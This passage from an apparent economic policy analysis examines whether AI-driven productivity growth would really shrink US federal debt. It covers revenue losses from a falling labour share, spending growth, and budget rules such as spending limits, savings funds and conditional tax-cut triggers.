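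An extra $1 trillion of income would therefore bring in $259 billion at the usual rate for these households, but only $150 billion if it all went to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that, over 30 years, an extra percentage point of annual TFP growth would lower debt by 94 percentage points of GDP if workers shared in the gains, but by only 49 if owners of capital received all of them. CBO projects debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056, so it would instead be 81 percent in the first case and 126 percent in the second.

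A Yale Budget Lab simulation suggests a similar loss over a shorter period. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher in a scenario with 3.3 percent growth and a falling labour share. If GDP grew by 3.3 instead of 1.8 percent a year for four years and revenue kept pace with it, the increase would be about $400 billion.

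Revenue could also fall if existing wages turned into profits. At the rates Dynan and colleagues use, each $100 billion that moved from wages to capital would reduce revenue by about $11 billion. It would take a shift of about $1.4 trillion to cancel the $150 billion in revenue from an extra $1 trillion of capital income. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, considers a collapse of the labour tax base highly unlikely because most displaced workers will find other jobs. That is a good argument against expecting revenue to fall, but it does not show that revenue will rise as fast as GDP, which would require wages to keep their share of income.

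Bales (2026), an economist at the German state development bank KfW, expects US revenue to grow faster than the economy because people with higher incomes pay higher tax rates. This effect appears to be small. CBO estimates that an extra half a percentage point of TFP growth a year would raise revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP after 30 years.

In the short term, revenue could rise or fall. Third Way, another think tank, notes that companies can deduct the cost of AI investments, which lowers the taxes they pay during the building boom. But if share prices rise, taxes on capital gains could bring in a lot of money, as they did in the 1990s. A government could then see strong revenue for a few years and wrongly conclude that AI had not damaged its tax base.

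### Why spending might not stay behind

Faster growth improves official debt projections mainly by shrinking government spending relative to the economy. When Dynan and colleagues added half a percentage point to annual TFP growth, with everyone sharing in the gains, debt after 30 years was 39 percentage points of GDP lower. Lower spending relative to GDP accounted for 30 of those points. Higher revenue accounted for only 2, and the remaining 7 came from the net effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

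The spending effect arises partly because Social Security, the federal pension programme, links new retirees' starting pensions to wages but afterwards raises them only in line with prices. Faster wage growth therefore increases pension spending slowly. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, the economist Kent Smetters thinks higher growth would do little to curb Social Security spending because of the link to wages. That seems fair for the very long run, but for the first few decades existing pensioners' benefits would fall behind wages.

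Health care spending is less certain. CBO holds Medicare spending constant for the first ten years of its faster-growth scenario, then lets spending per patient rise with GDP per person. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes a model in which increases in health spending and interest costs exceed the extra revenue. That result is more pessimistic than CBO's or Dynan and colleagues', and it depends on productivity gains elsewhere making health care much more expensive.

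The rest of the improvement depends on Congress letting other spending shrink relative to GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt this will happen, because defence spending has had no trend relative to GDP for three decades and other annually approved spending has had none for six. Soldiers and teachers would also expect pay rises if private wages went up. CBO made a similar assumption in 2001, when it projected that annually approved spending would grow only with inflation and fall from 6.3 to 5.1 percent of GDP. New spending laws then became one of the largest causes of the missing surplus. Today CBO projects a fall from 5.9 to 4.8 percent by 2036, and AEI points out that the whole improvement in the projected primary deficit depends on that fall.

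### Ways to protect a budget

Publishing a range of scenarios is useful only if it affects decisions. CBO published a range in 2001, but Congress still treated the central projection as money it could spend. A stronger rule would require any tax cut or new benefit to be affordable in the pessimistic scenarios too. For AI, those should include both slow growth and fast growth with a falling wage share, because either can cause a budget shortfall.

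Independent forecasters can protect a budget from a government's optimism, but not from mistakes that most economists share. In January 2001 CBO, the Clinton administration and private forecasters all expected too much growth. The OBR, which is also independent, overestimated British productivity growth for most of the years before its 2025 downgrade. Independent forecasts would be more useful for AI than they were in 2001, because CBO and the White House now disagree by more than a percentage point a year.

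A spending rule can make a budget less dependent on the output gap. In 2024 the European Union replaced its annual structural-balance targets with limits on the growth of each country's net spending. Net spending excludes interest and the part of unemployment benefits caused by a weak economy, and governments can spend more if they raise taxes to pay for it. Economists still use potential output to set the limits, but the limits are normally set for four or five years, so a new estimate of the gap does not immediately change what a government may spend.

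For a government that spends half of GDP, revising the gap by three points changes the structural balance by 1.5 percent of GDP at once. If spending may grow only as fast as potential output, an error of half a point in potential growth changes the allowed spending by 0.25 percent of GDP in the first year and about 1.25 percent after five. Because the error builds gradually, the government has time to notice it. During an AI boom, though, spending limits based on old growth rates would shrink public services relative to the economy, and voters might not accept that for long.

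Governments can also wait for revenue to arrive before committing it. This is safer than relying on a forecast, but a simple rule requiring three years of actual surpluses would still have allowed the 2001 US tax cuts just before the recession. The federal government had already run surpluses for three years. Ireland and Spain also had actual surpluses.

A better rule would leave out revenue that booms tend to inflate, such as taxes on capital gains and on the profits of a few large companies, and set it aside for repaying debt or saving. Ireland has done something like this since 2024, putting 0.8 percent of GDP a year into a long-term savings fund because a handful of foreign companies pay much of its corporation tax.

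Governments can also make commitments conditional. *Greenspan's Notorious 2001 Congressional Testimony* (Salmon, 2007) relays the economist Brad DeLong's defence that Greenspan attached many cautions and triggers to his support for tax cuts. The triggers would have limited the cuts if surpluses fell short, but Congress did not include them. Triggers work best when they postpone a tax cut that has not yet started. A trigger that raised taxes as soon as revenue fell would make a recession worse.

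Waiting also hurts workers if AI displaces many of them. Dynan and colleagues note that by the time Congress discussed how to help people who had lost jobs to Chinese competition in the 2000s, much of the harm was already entrenched. They suggest starting small programmes now, or passing laws that expand support automatically if unemployment stays above a set level. A government can do this while delaying permanent tax cuts, since help for displaced workers costs little if few people lose their jobs.
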